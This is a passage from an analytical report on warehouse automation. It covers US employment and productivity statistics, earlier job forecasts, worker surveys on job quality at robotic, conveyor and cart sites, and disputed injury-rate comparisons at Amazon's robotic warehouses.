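The sector then shrank again for a few months. In September 2025 it had 14,800 fewer jobs than a year earlier, and by January 2026 the gap was 55,000, or about 3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage*. The Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts warehousing at 1,839,200 jobs in October 2026, 700 fewer than in October 2025 after seasonal adjustment. In November the wider transport and warehousing sector lost 13,000 jobs, the Bureau reported. Couriers lost 22,000, so the rest of the sector, which includes warehousing, gained about 9,000 overall.

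The courier industry, which includes UPS, had 10,100 more jobs in October 2026 than a year earlier, even though UPS was cutting tens of thousands of positions. This supports the view that some of the jobs UPS cut moved to other employers. The official count misses some of the work that moved because it leaves out self-employed people, such as the gig drivers who deliver from Amazon's same-day centers.

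### Twice as much labor per unit

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also estimates how much warehouses produce. The table combines four of its annual series for transportation and warehousing (employment, hours worked, real sectoral output and labor productivity), with 2014 set to 100.

| Year | Jobs | Hours worked | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 75 | 77 | 61 | 79 |
| 2014 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
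| 2019 | 163 | 164 | 120 | 74 |
| 2021 | 225 | 222 | 134 | 60 |
| 2022 | 253 | 247 | 132 | 53 |
| 2024 | 248 | 242 | 121 | 50 |
| 2025 | 249 | 243 | – | – |

The decade to 2014 looks like what companies promise from automation. Labor per unit of output fell by about a fifth, so output had to grow by about 26% to keep hours level. It grew by 65%, and hours rose by 30%. Amazon bought its first shelf-carrying robots only in 2012, so older technology must account for most of the fall in labor per unit.

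The pattern reversed between 2014 and 2024. Output grew by only 21% while hours grew by 142%, so each unit of output took twice as much labor by the end of the decade. Output per hour in 2024 was barely above its 1992 level. The warehouse boom therefore isn't an example of the productivity effect, which depends on falling labor per unit.

The think tank ITIF centered its 2023 paper on this decline. It wrote that since 2015 the industry's output had risen by 39%, productivity had fallen by 35% and hours had "ballooned 170 percent". These three numbers can't all be right. If output rose by 39% and hours rose by 170%, output per hour fell by 49%, not 35%. ITIF's figures for output and productivity imply that hours rose by about 114%.

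ITIF's chart of annual changes runs from 2015 to 2021, so its base year is 2014. Current official figures show that from 2014 to 2021 hours rose 122%, output rose 34% and productivity fell 40%. Measured from 2015, hours rose 103% and productivity fell 36%. ITIF was therefore roughly right about output and productivity but probably wrong about hours, which rose by far less than 170%.

### Falling productivity in a decade of robots

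ITIF blames the decline in productivity on small online orders, old buildings and the pandemic. The pandemic can't have started it, because output per hour had already fallen 26% by 2019. Old buildings explain why productivity did not rise better than they explain why it fell. The average American warehouse was 43 years old in 2022, and only 6% were less than ten years old, so most had little room for modern machines. But most of those buildings were already standing when productivity peaked in 2014.

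The change in orders explains more. A warehouse that supplies shops sends out whole pallets, while one that supplies households picks and packs a few items at a time. Suppose it takes 10 hours of work to ship 1,000 items on pallets, and 100 hours to ship the same number as single orders. A warehouse that ships 900 items on pallets and 100 as single orders needs 19 hours. If half of its items become single orders, and robots cut the labor for these by a quarter, it needs 42.5 hours, compared with 55 hours without the robots. Its productivity has still fallen by 55%.

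In this example, hours more than double even though the robots eliminate almost a quarter of the work that would otherwise have been needed. The national figures can't be used to calculate how large that saving has been, because nobody measures the mix of orders in every building.

Parcel counts provide a rough check on this explanation. ITIF cites an estimate that Americans shipped 11.8 billion parcels in 2015 and 21.2 billion in 2022, an increase of 80%. Official warehouse output rose by only 27% over those years, so it probably misses much of the extra handling. However, hours worked rose by 125%, more than parcels did. Some of that difference may be because warehouses now pack parcels that shops or post rooms once packed, but there is no sign in these figures that robots were reducing the sector's overall labor per parcel.

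The gains are also hard to measure because many fulfillment centers serve the retailer that owns them, so no market price reflects the value of faster delivery. Some of the gain may appear in the retailers' statistics instead. Productivity at nonstore retailers, most of which sell online, rose 12.8% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Warehouses also do work that shoppers used to do without pay, such as finding goods on a shelf and carrying them home. Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, used a national survey of how Americans spend their time to estimate how much time shoppers have saved (Mandel 2020). Between 2007 and 2018, the time each person spent shopping for things other than groceries and gasoline fell by 27%, which saved 10.5 billion hours in 2018. That is more than four times the roughly 2.3 billion hours that people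 worked in warehouses that year. Some of the saving may not come from warehouses, since people can also shorten shopping trips by comparing products online first. But the estimate is large enough to suggest that much warehouse work is paid work that shoppers used to do for free, which supports the view that technology can create jobs. However, online shopping created these jobs, and robots came later to reduce its cost.

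The official data since 2022 are less clear. The series in the table shows output per hour falling by 5% in 2023, which would mean that jobs stopped growing because warehouses had less work. But an August 2026 update from the Bureau of Labor Statistics shows output per hour rising by 9% that year in general warehousing, which has more than nine in ten of the industry's jobs. Both figures can hardly be right, and the later one probably reflects revised data. If it does, output grew by about 5% in 2023 while employment fell, as one would expect if robots or better management had begun to save labor across the sector. The same thing could have happened if warehouses that hired too many people during the pandemic let some of them go.

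### Work that moved out of the shops

An online order replaces work in a shop, such as filling shelves and running the till, with work in a warehouse and a van. Counting only the warehouse work makes the change look like pure growth. Between 2007 and 2022, hours worked in transport and warehousing rose by 35.1%, while hours in retail fell by 8.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expanded Retail Sector*, an experimental measure that combines the two. Retail is much larger, so the gain was roughly 3.9 billion hours and the loss roughly 2.4 billion.

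Only part of that transport work serves shops and their customers, and nobody knows the exact share, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried several assumptions. If all of it does, combined hours rose by 4% over the 15 years. If half does, they fell by about 1%, and if a tenth does, they fell by 7%. The volume of goods sold meanwhile rose by about 43%. On the middle assumption, labor per unit fell by about 31%, so volume would have had to grow by 45% to keep hours level. Hours spent selling and delivering goods therefore held nearly steady, but the warehouse boom in the employment statistics disappears once shops are included.

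Chava, Oettl and colleagues measured the effect on shops more directly in *Creative Destruction?* (2022), a working paper later published in *Management Science*. They studied a large online retailer, unnamed but with a history that matches Amazon's, as it grew from three fulfillment centers in 2000 to more than 90 by the end of 2016. Using payroll records for 2.6 million retail workers, about 18% of the American total, they compared counties that had just received a fulfillment center with counties that would receive one later. This is safer than a comparison with the whole country, because the retailer preferred richer and more densely populated places.

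After a center opened, the labor income of retail workers in the same county fell by 2.4% on average. Hourly workers lost 2.5%, or about $825 a year, mostly because they worked fewer hours. Part-time workers lost more, as did the youngest and oldest. Workers up to 100 miles away also lost income, but those farther away did not. Some people who already relied heavily on credit cards fell behind on their payments.

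The shops sold 4% less and cut their staff by 2.1%. Their chance of closing in a given year rose by 3 percentage points from an average of 13.6%, and small and young shops were the most likely to close. For whole counties, Chava and colleagues estimate 938 fewer retail jobs per quarter, against 256 more in transport and warehousing and 143 more in restaurants. These gains replace about 43% of the lost retail jobs. The numbers are averages over counties and quarters, so they don't give the total effect of one building.

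The main doubt about this result is that the retailer chose where to build. If it had picked places where shops were already declining, the estimated harm would include losses that were coming anyway. Chava and colleagues found no sign of that. Retail income and employment followed similar paths in the two groups of counties before the openings, and the retailer tended to choose counties with fast-growing populations, which should make the harm look smaller than it was. They also got similar results using an instrumental variable that combined the distance to the nearest large postal facility with the generosity of state subsidies.

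This study does not cover robots, and a fulfillment center without machines would also have taken customers from nearby shops. But its findings bear on Amazon's argument that robots bring in extra orders by making delivery faster. The losses stopped beyond 100 miles from a center, and Chava and colleagues link this limit to faster delivery near the centers. If faster delivery wins the orders, then some of the jobs that Brady expects robots to support come at the expense of jobs at local shops.

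In *Unfulfilled Promises* (2018), Jones and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to American unions, found that when Amazon opened a fulfillment center, warehousing employment in the county rose by about 30% but total private employment did not rise. Politicians who had offered subsidies in return for jobs could take this as a failure. It is weaker evidence that jobs were lost elsewhere in the county, because warehousing is only about 1% of employment nationally. A 30% rise therefore adds a few tenths of a percent to a typical county's total, which ordinary fluctuations can hide. The payroll evidence that shops near fulfillment centers lost income and staff is more convincing, and it makes a full offset of the warehouse gains plausible.

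### Frey and Osborne's 2013 ratings

The best-known forecast for these jobs is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerization, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. A statistical model then extended those judgments to 702 occupations, using official ratings of how much dexterity, originality and social skill each requires.

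Transport and logistics ranked among the most exposed fields. Forklift and other industrial truck operators had an estimated 93% probability of computerization, people who move freight and stock by hand 85%, and stock clerks and order fillers 64%, but hand packers only 38%. Truck drivers were also rated high-risk, on the assumption that driverless vehicles would arrive.

Warehouse employment rose by about 160% between 2013 and 2025. Many newspaper readers had understood the 47% figure as a forecast of vanishing jobs, and for warehouses that forecast was badly wrong. But Frey and Osborne had estimated only which jobs computers could technically take over, and said that they made no attempt to predict how many would actually disappear, so employment growth can't refute their claim.

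That claim has held only in part, since machines now do much of the carrying inside the most advanced buildings but people still do most of the grasping. Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as an obstacle, yet they rated jobs that consist largely of grasping awkward objects as high-risk. They also rated whole occupations, although machines have taken over some warehouse tasks much sooner than others. The low rating for packers looks odd in hindsight, since ITIF cites a 2019 Reuters report on machines at Amazon that pack orders and replace jobs.

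Demand, rather than any of these factors, explains the size of the forecast error on employment. The number of online orders that people had to pick one by one grew so much that even a machine that removed a quarter of the work from every order would not have offset the growth. A forecast based only on what machines can do leaves out this growth. However, two decades from 2013 run to 2033, and a high technical risk could still lead to job losses if demand for warehouse work stops growing.

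### Gutelius and Theodore's 2019 forecast

Beth Gutelius and Nik Theodore studied the industry itself in *The Future of Warehouse Work* (2019), a report for the labor center of the University of California, Berkeley, and Working Partnerships USA, a Californian workers' organization. They expected no dramatic loss of jobs over the next five to ten years, but they expected many jobs to get worse as employers used technology to speed up the work, monitor people more closely and lower the skill required. Warehouse operators are slow to buy expensive machines because they compete on cost and earn thin margins, a point for which ITIF relied on this report.

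Seven years later, the employment half of the forecast has held. Jobs in 2025 were 52% above their 2019 level, and hours were up 49%. Luck helped, because nobody in 2019 could have foreseen the surge in online shopping during the pandemic. Without it, the forecast would have faced a much harder test. But the reasoning was also sound. Most American warehouses still lack advanced robots, and a survey of how operators buy equipment was a better guide to the timing of adoption than ratings of what computers can do.

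The forecast about job quality is harder to check against employment data. Gutelius and Theodore warned of stagnant wages, and pay data don't clearly confirm this. ITIF reports that warehouse pay rose 41% over the past decade, but that was only slightly more than the rise in consumer prices, and employers were competing hard for staff at the time. Yilmaz and Peukert's finding that a multinational logistics company used more temporary workers after automating fits the warning better.

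Gutelius and Theodore's ten-year forecast runs to 2029, and the industry has stopped growing. Hours worked were 3.64 billion in 2025, 1.5% below the 2022 peak, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A sudden collapse in the next three years would contradict the forecast, but a long plateau would not. Amazon's plan to double its sales by 2033 without adding American workers points to a plateau. A plateau would count against the headcount claim, because rising online sales would once have brought hundreds of thousands of new jobs.

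## Worker surveys and fieldwork: tasks, skill, pay and control

Gutelius and Theodore also forecast that technology would make many warehouse jobs worse. Surveys and interviews can test this claim where employment statistics can't, because workers know how much they decide for themselves and whether they still learn anything on the job. But workers' opinions of a robot depend on what they compare it with, and most surveys don't specify the comparison.

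*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski 2025) compares three technologies within one American online retailer, given the pseudonym Sigma. Sigma has about 25 fulfillment centers, each with 50 to 400 non-union hourly workers. The centers handle the same products with the same job roles and procedures, but roughly a third use robots, a third use conveyors and a third use carts that workers pull by hand.

### One retailer, three ways to pick an order

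Workers who pull carts, which weigh hundreds of pounds when full, have to know where the products are, but they set their own pace and route and can chat with colleagues, although managers discourage chatting. At conveyor sites, boxes travel on a belt to pickers who each stay in a small zone between the belt and the shelves. Robotic sites usually have both goods-to-person robots and autonomous mobile robots, and both kinds choose the route. The worker can start and stop the robot but has to wait for it before beginning the next task.

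Kowalski's team surveyed workers at five robotic, five cart and six conveyor sites in late 2022 and mid-2023. Just over half of the eligible workers responded, and 1,506 gave complete answers. The table shows the differences on scales from 0 to 1, after adjusting for pay, tenure, department, age and other characteristics. A dagger marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

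| Measure | Robots compared with carts | Conveyors compared with carts | Goods-to-person compared with mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | −0.066† | −0.068† | −0.030 |
| Skill use (variety and learning) | −0.059† | −0.064† | −0.084 |
| Mental demands | −0.032 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Physical demands | +0.031 | +0.032 | +0.078† |
| Supervisor support | −0.035 | −0.034 | −0.040† |
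| Coworker support | −0.048† | −0.034 | −0.068† |
| Job security | −0.069† | −0.067 | −0.080† |
| Job satisfaction | −0.062† | −0.064† | −0.097 |
| Intention to quit | +0.080† | +0.055 | +0.065 |
| Alienation | +0.060† | +0.041† | +0.053† |

Workers at the robotic sites reported less say over their work, less variety and less job security than workers at the cart sites. They were also less satisfied and more inclined to look for another job. The gaps were moderate. Satisfaction, for instance, was about 0.6 points lower on a ten-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Robotic and conveyor sites did not differ significantly on any measure, so replacing conveyors with robots may change job quality very little. The robots also did not clearly make the work less physically demanding, though the survey measured this only by asking whether people had enough energy left after work.

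Robots made the job much quicker to learn. A Sigma employee who wrote training materials said pickers could work with robots after an hour of training, while the other methods took several weeks to learn. This fits the idea that robots take over the more expert part of a picker's work. But conveyor pickers, who also need weeks of training, reported just as little variety as people at the robotic sites, so a job that takes longer to learn is not necessarily more interesting.

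At the cart sites, workers who pulled the carts reported higher physical and mental demands than colleagues in other departments, but were also more satisfied. This complicates the common argument that robots improve jobs by removing the hard parts. Some of these workers may value the freedom of the job more than they mind its physical demands.

### Why workstations score worse than mobile robots

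A worker at a goods-to-person station has only a few feet to move in, and colleagues can't enter the area. The worker repeats a small set of motions and can't easily talk to anyone or ask for help. A picker who works with a mobile robot still walks through the building and meets other people. Among workers at Sigma's robotic sites, station users reported higher physical demands, less support and less job security than mobile-robot users. Their satisfaction was also 0.097 lower, although that gap is less certain.

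Both kinds of robot choose the route and leave the worker little to decide, so they differed little in decision authority. If workers mainly missed that authority, the two kinds should be similarly unpopular. The larger gaps in support and physical demands suggest that confinement matters more.

If equal numbers of Sigma's workers used each kind of robot, the satisfaction gap of 0.062 between robotic and cart sites would average a gap of about 0.01 for workers accompanied by mobile robots and 0.11 for those at robotic stations. This rough calculation combines two separate comparisons, but it suggests that accompanying robots may be about as satisfying to work with as carts. Amazon's best-known warehouse robots are the station kind.

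Kowalski also cites earlier research with similar conclusions. In *The role of robotization in work design* (2023), Berkers, Rispens and Le Blanc compared eight warehouses and found that robots set the pace and location of work, which reduced workers' sense of control, and that tasks became simpler and more monotonous. In a 2021 book on Amazon, Delfanti described workers with mixed feelings about its shelf-carrying robots, which had spared them the walking but left them isolated and sore from repeating the same motions.

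### No layoffs, and less job security

Managers at Sigma said they had not laid off workers after adopting robots. Kowalski had access to personnel records, which support this and are better evidence than the company's own assurances. Workers at the robotic sites still felt less secure in their jobs, including those who didn't use the robots. They may have been wrong about the risk, or they may have been thinking of future automation.

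The absence of layoffs may not be a good guide to what would happen elsewhere. Kowalski found no significant difference in productivity between the three technologies at Sigma, though with so few sites, a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed. If the robots saved little labor, there was no surplus of workers to dismiss. Turnover would have made dismissals unnecessary in any case, since only 34% of the workers surveyed at the robotic sites had been there before the robots arrived.

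### How far to trust the comparison

The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show how the same workers' jobs changed when robots arrived. Sigma also didn't choose its robotic sites at random, and managers gave reasons including the building's age, order volume and staffing. But Kowalski found that building size and headcount were not related to the technology, and the results held after excluding people who had worked at a robotic site before it adopted robots. For people who used the machines directly, the results also held in comparisons with colleagues in the same building, which makes differences in management a less likely explanation.

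The small number of sites is a more serious problem. Before adjustment, workers at robotic sites rated their satisfaction at 6.94 out of 10, slightly above the 6.84 at cart sites, and the average intention to quit was the same. Satisfaction is lower at robotic sites only after adjustment, and most of that gap comes from allowing for when each site took the survey and whether it had taken part in an unrelated trial of problem-solving committees. These adjustments are sensible, but they rely on comparisons among just 16 buildings. Decision authority, skill use and job security were lower at the robotic sites even before adjustment, so the evidence that robots narrow the job is firmer than the evidence that they make people unhappy.

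The results all come from self-reports, several of them from a single question, and exclude anyone who had already left because they disliked the robots. Kowalski also left out temporary workers, about 10% of Sigma's workforce. Temporary workers may matter more elsewhere, since Yilmaz and Peukert found greater use of them after automation.

### Interviews in nine European companies

In *Humans in Digitalised Logistics*, Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues (2025) studied nine companies that operate warehouses, three each in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom. They interviewed 81 warehouse workers and 71 managers and other staff at these companies, plus 85 people at organizations such as unions, employers' associations and technology suppliers. They chose the companies for variety, so the interviews can show how technology changes a job, but not how often.

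Like Kowalski, they found that jobs had become narrower and lonelier, especially at goods-to-person stations. One British worker went from about 20,000 steps a day to between 1,000 and 2,000. A warehouse engineer in Belgium said of the picking stations, "There's a lot less human contact." But some workers, particularly students and others who didn't plan to stay, liked the predictability and low responsibility. A British union official said automation had helped some older colleagues keep working for longer. For these older workers, a less physically demanding job may be worth some loss of variety.

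Robots can't explain all the loss of skill that the interviewees described. All nine companies used warehouse management software, even at sites where people did most of the work by hand. The software sends each instruction to a scanner, screen or headset. A Polish technology consultant said that with such software a new worker can start after an hour of training and a tour, and work reasonably well within a week. If the software had already taken over planning routes, robots had less skill left to remove. Comparing robots with Sigma's carts, which still depend on workers knowing the building, may therefore make robots look worse than comparing them with a modern manual warehouse would.

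The same software records what workers do. At one British retailer, according to a union representative, two weeks of underperformance triggered an automatic email, which the manager had to forward and which could lead to dismissal. Other sites used the data much less strictly. The interviews suggest that the choice of targets and penalties matters a good deal, whatever machine the worker uses.

Employers also decide how to use the effort that machines save. IFOW's *Digitalization of Logistics Work*, a summary of fieldwork on order picking, reports that companies used these savings almost exclusively to intensify the work, which cancelled the ergonomic benefits. Sigma seems to be an exception, since Kowalski found no significant difference in productivity standards between its robotic sites and its other sites. Amazon, by contrast, expected its pickers to pick more once robots meant they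 no longer had to walk.

### What changes when people lead the robot

Experiments can isolate a robot's effect better than surveys, because the researchers decide who works with it and how. In *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers*, Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster (2023) had people pick orders while either leading a robot or following one. Both arrangements raised pickers' job satisfaction, but following the robot raised it more and also raised their self-esteem.

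This seems to contradict the Sigma survey, but the experiment used robots that accompany a picker, the kind that workers at Sigma also liked better. If pickers were happiest when the robot led, losing control over the route can't be the main reason that people dislike robotic work. However, an experiment can't show how someone feels after a year of the same job, and the pickers may have enjoyed the robots partly because the machines were new.

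Pickers may not prefer the most productive arrangement. MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) summarizes a Harvard Business Review article about an experiment in which productivity was 8.3% higher when people led the robots. The article attributes the gain to the motivation that comes with greater autonomy. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that satisfaction rose more when the robot led. Perhaps pickers set a faster pace than the robot would.

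Besides deciding who leads, an employer could improve robotic jobs in several ways without changing the robot. In the European study, one company had people work in pairs at conveyor stations, and another rotated workers between tasks, which an extra person on each shift made easier. At a company that set targets for teams instead of individuals, workers reported less stress and more willingness to help each other, and turnover was lower.

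Workers had little influence over such choices. Only two of the six British and Polish companies involved them in decisions about technology. Where workers did have a say, they sometimes changed the outcome. At a British supermarket company whose union agreement covers new technology, workers tried out a robotic picking arm and said it wasn't what they needed, and the company didn't buy it. A Belgian warehouse stopped a switch to handheld scanners after workers who tested them complained of neck strain.

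### How many better jobs, and for whom?

The pay-and-promotion claim depends partly on how many technical jobs the robots create. A manager at a heavily automated Amazon fulfillment center told The New York Times that about 100 of its 2,500 jobs, or 4%, involved overseeing robots (cited in Landymore, *Robots Are About to Outnumber Humans At Amazon Warehouses*). If people stay in these jobs for five years on average, about 20 open up each year. Even if the company filled them all from the warehouse floor, there would be one opening a year for every 120 other workers.

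The new jobs also have to be weighed against those that robots make unnecessary. Amazon expected its Shreveport site to employ 2,500 people at full size. If robots reduce staffing there by 25%, as Amazon estimated for the site's first year, it would have needed about 3,330 people without them. If 100 of the 2,500 look after robots, the robots would have created 100 jobs and removed the need for about 930 others, or roughly nine for each new one. Ken Jones, who manages Amazon's Delaware center, told WHYY that the worker's role had shifted from lifting to keeping the robots running. That may be true of the people who tend the robotic arms, but it wouldn't be true of most workers at a site where 4% of the staff have robot-related jobs.

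Some workers do move into robot-related jobs. Neisha Cruz worked as an Amazon picker in Connecticut for five years before training to oversee robotic systems, Landymore reports. It is less clear what Amazon's 700,000 "upskilled" workers learned, and the total doesn't separate long apprenticeships from short courses. Most of them can't have moved into robot-related work. If 4% of Amazon's 1.56 million employees held such jobs, there would be about 62,000 of them, fewer than one for every eleven people trained. The others may have benefited by learning skills for a different career, but that would be evidence about Amazon's training programs, not about automation.

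In the European warehouses, the new technical jobs often went to outsiders. More than 50 engineers worked at one highly automated British site, all employed by the company that supplied the storage system. An operations manager in Belgium said their company couldn't find enough technicians and relied on another firm to supply them. Even so, Zanoni and colleagues found few formal training courses for warehouse workers, and temporary workers had the least access to them. Some sites had also removed steps on the way to supervisor. At one British retailer, a union representative saw little point in becoming a team manager, because a good worker with a bonus could earn as much.

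There is little sign that the remaining jobs pay more. In the European study, most warehouse workers earned just above the minimum wage. One British worker was still at that level after 16 years and several added responsibilities. At Sigma, the average hourly wage was $22.31 at robotic sites, $21.87 at conveyor sites and $21.47 at cart sites. Kowalski found that the 84-cent difference between robotic and cart sites, about 4%, was not statistically significant. Robots may not have caused the difference in any case, since workers at the robotic sites were also older and had been there longer on average.

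Even if the robots caused all of it, 84 cents probably wouldn't make up for the drawbacks that workers reported. At Sigma, each extra dollar an hour was associated with a 0.010 drop in the intention to quit. At that rate, offsetting the 0.080 increase associated with robots would take about $8 an hour. This is only a rough guide, because pay varies little within one company and the relationship may not be causal. Autor and Thompson's theory also predicts low pay growth for work that anyone can learn in an hour.

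### The robot maker's survey

The most favorable evidence comes from Exotec, a company that sells warehouse robots. Its *Nearly Half of Warehouse Workers Receive Raises Because of Warehouse Automation* (2025) reports an online survey of 400 American warehouse floor workers. Of those surveyed, 49% said they had received pay increases because of automation, 63% reported higher job satisfaction with automation than with manual work, and a majority reported less physical strain.

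The finding on pay is the weaker of the two. Warehouse wages were rising quickly at the time, so many workers would have gotten a raise anyway, and few could know what their pay would have been without the machines. Only about 40% agreed that working with automation makes a raise or promotion more likely, and presumably anyone who had received a raise because of it would have agreed. To support the headline claim, the survey would have needed to compare raises at automated warehouses with raises at similar manual ones.

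The sample is also small and probably not representative. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for bias in who chooses to answer online surveys. The survey missed people who had left warehouse work because they disliked working with machines. The word "automation" is also broad enough to cover anything from a conveyor to a robotic arm.

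Exotec has an interest in the survey's results. Its *Warehouse Worker Sentiment* (2025), the page that promotes the full report, addresses companies that hesitate to automate because they worry about the effect on their staff. Outside firms prepared and distributed the survey, which offers some protection against biased fieldwork, but Exotec decided what to publicize. Exotec's interest doesn't make the answers false, and some are unfavorable to automation. For example, it classified 32% of workers as reluctant about robots.

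Exotec's satisfaction result and Kowalski's could both be accurate, because most workers can prefer robots even if average satisfaction falls. Exotec's percentage shows how many people are better off, but not how much the others lose. If 63 people in 100 gain half a point on a ten-point scale and the other 37 lose two and a half, the average drops by 0.6, about the gap Kowalski found between robotic and cart sites.

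## Injury records: are automated warehouses safer?

Robots that bring shelves to pickers save them miles of walking, but workers at the robotic sites Kowalski surveyed didn't report clearly lighter physical demands. Injury records are a firmer test of whether automation makes warehouses safer. American warehouses with 20 or more employees must file a yearly injury count with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), so unions, academics and companies can all use the same data. They have still reached nearly opposite conclusions about Amazon, the subject of most of the research.

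### One injury, three labels

Employers must record a work injury if the worker needs more than first aid, misses work or can't do their normal job. The *recordable rate* is the number of these injuries per 100 full-time workers, which is equivalent to 200,000 hours of work. An injury is *lost-time* if the worker stays home and *light-duty* if the worker comes in but does easier tasks.

| What happens after the injury | Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | Union coalition | Amazon |
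|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment, then normal work | Non-severe | Not serious | Recordable |
| Light duty | Non-severe | Serious | Recordable |
| Time off work | Severe | Serious | Recordable and lost-time |

The coalition is the Strategic Organizing Center, which four unions, including the Teamsters, formed to support organizing. Amazon objects that a "serious injury rate" is not a regulatory metric, Occupational Health & Safety (2023) reported. The objection is mostly about the name, because the coalition's rate counts the same cases as OSHA's rate for days away, restricted or transferred.

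The light-duty row matters most because strains and sprains make up about 57% of Amazon's recordable injuries, and a strained shoulder can count as severe or non-severe depending on whether the site can offer easier work.

### Fewer lost days, more strains

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran published the main academic study in the journal ILR Review in 2025. They used records from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They found 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones at robotic fulfillment centers than at traditional ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*.

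The study's percentages imply that total injuries are higher in a robotic building whenever non-severe injuries are more than about a third of all injuries at the traditional site. In 2019, Amazon's traditional centers for small goods had about 3.7 severe (lost-time) and 2.5 non-severe recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. At those rates, a building with 1,000 workers would have 37 severe and 25 non-severe injuries a year, or 62 in all. Applying the study's percentages gives 22 severe and 44 non-severe injuries in a robotic building, or 66 in all. With 2020 rates, the total would rise from 53 to 67.

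The term "non-severe" can also be misleading. In 2021, roughly two-thirds of Amazon's serious injuries were light-duty cases, and seriously injured warehouse workers spent an average of 62 days at home or on restricted work.

The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which is the study's best clue to the cause. A building has the same robots and layout in the week of Prime Day as in the week before, so neither can explain a sudden rise. Higher order volume can explain it, because people have to work faster. But peak weeks also bring overtime and inexperienced seasonal workers, and robotic sites may hire more beginners than other sites because their jobs are quicker to learn. The timing therefore suggests that a faster pace of work caused the rise, but doesn't prove it.

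Burtch and colleagues also analyzed thousands of Reddit posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting", but some said they were expected to pick two to three times as fast as at traditional sites and that the repetition made them "zone out". The posts can't show how common these experiences were, because people choose whether to post, but they do suggest how the same robots could prevent falls and cause strains.

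A higher picking rate also means fewer injuries per item. Suppose robots let 750 people do the work of 1,000, which is roughly Amazon's estimate for Shreveport. At the robotic site's injury rate in the 2019 example, about 50 of the 750 would be injured in a year, compared with 62 of the 1,000 at the traditional site. Amazon could truthfully say that fewer people get hurt for the same number of orders, although each remaining worker would face a slightly higher risk.

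### Why the union coalition found the opposite of Amazon

The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021) compared 46 robotic and 20 non-robotic "sortable" centers, which handle small and medium-sized goods. In 2019 the robotic centers had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, 54% more than the 5.1 at the others. The table combines that analysis with the 2021 figures from the coalition's *The Injury Machine*, also per 100 full-time workers.

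| Year | Lost time: robotic / other | Light duty: robotic / other | All recordable: robotic / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.1 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 8.7 / 5.8 |
| 2018 | 6.4 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 5.5 |
| 2019 | 4.6 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 1.5 | 8.9 / 6.2 |
| 2020 | 1.7 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 2.5 | 6.1 / 5.3 |
| 2021 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 3.5 | 7.3 / 5.7 |

In its text for 2021, the coalition calls 7.3 and 5.7 "serious" injury rates, but they include every recordable injury. The serious rates were about 6.5 and 5.0, so the gap was still around 30%.

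Definitions explain only part of the disagreement with Burtch and colleagues. Until 2019 even lost-time injuries, their "severe" category, were more common at the coalition's robotic centers. The samples probably also differ. Their sample of more than 140 warehouses must include many that the coalition left out, such as those for bulky goods, where workers lift heavier items. If most of those buildings had no robots and the study didn't fully adjust for what they handled, some of the safety benefit it attributes to robots would come from lighter products.

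Record-keeping may also explain some of the 40% drop. In 2018 Amazon began creating more light-duty posts for injured workers, and lost-time cases fell from 78% of its serious injuries in 2017 to 35% in 2021. The safety director for its robotic warehouses had written in an internal email that the program could reduce lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%. Between 2018 and 2020 the lost-time rate fell by 73% at robotic sites and 43% at other sites, while light-duty injuries rose at both. If robotic sites adopted the program faster, some of the apparent shift from severe to non-severe injuries came from reassigning injured workers rather than from milder injuries. In the 2019 example, sending 15 injured workers to light duty instead of home would account for 15 of the 19 extra non-severe injuries.

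Amazon reported that in 2022 the recordable injury rate was 15% lower and the lost-time injury rate 18% lower at Amazon Robotics sites than at "non-robotics sites". The second group could include very different buildings, such as delivery stations, which had 9.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2020, compared with 6.3 at fulfillment centers. If three-quarters of the work in the non-robotics group took place at stations with that 9.5 rate, and the rest at traditional sortable centers with the 2021 rate of 5.7, the group would average about 8.6. Robotic centers at 7.3 would then look 15% safer, even though they had a higher injury rate than the traditional centers most like them.

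Robotic sites may also have become safer. In the coalition's figures, the gap in recordable injuries between robotic and other sites narrowed from 44% in 2019 to 28% in 2021, though a complete reversal within a year would be surprising. The advantage Amazon reported for robotic sites shrank to 8.5% in 2023.

OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a finding by the news organization Reveal that the serious injury rate at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots were introduced. This is only one building, and journalists had reason to pick a striking case.

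### What Amazon's own studies found about pace

In March 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people for working too slowly, and in October it brought back a revised version of the policy. That year the recordable injury rate fell by 31% at its robotic centers and by 15% at the others. The larger drop at the robotic centers is what one would expect if robots cause injuries partly by setting a fast pace, although distancing rules and extra leave also changed the work.

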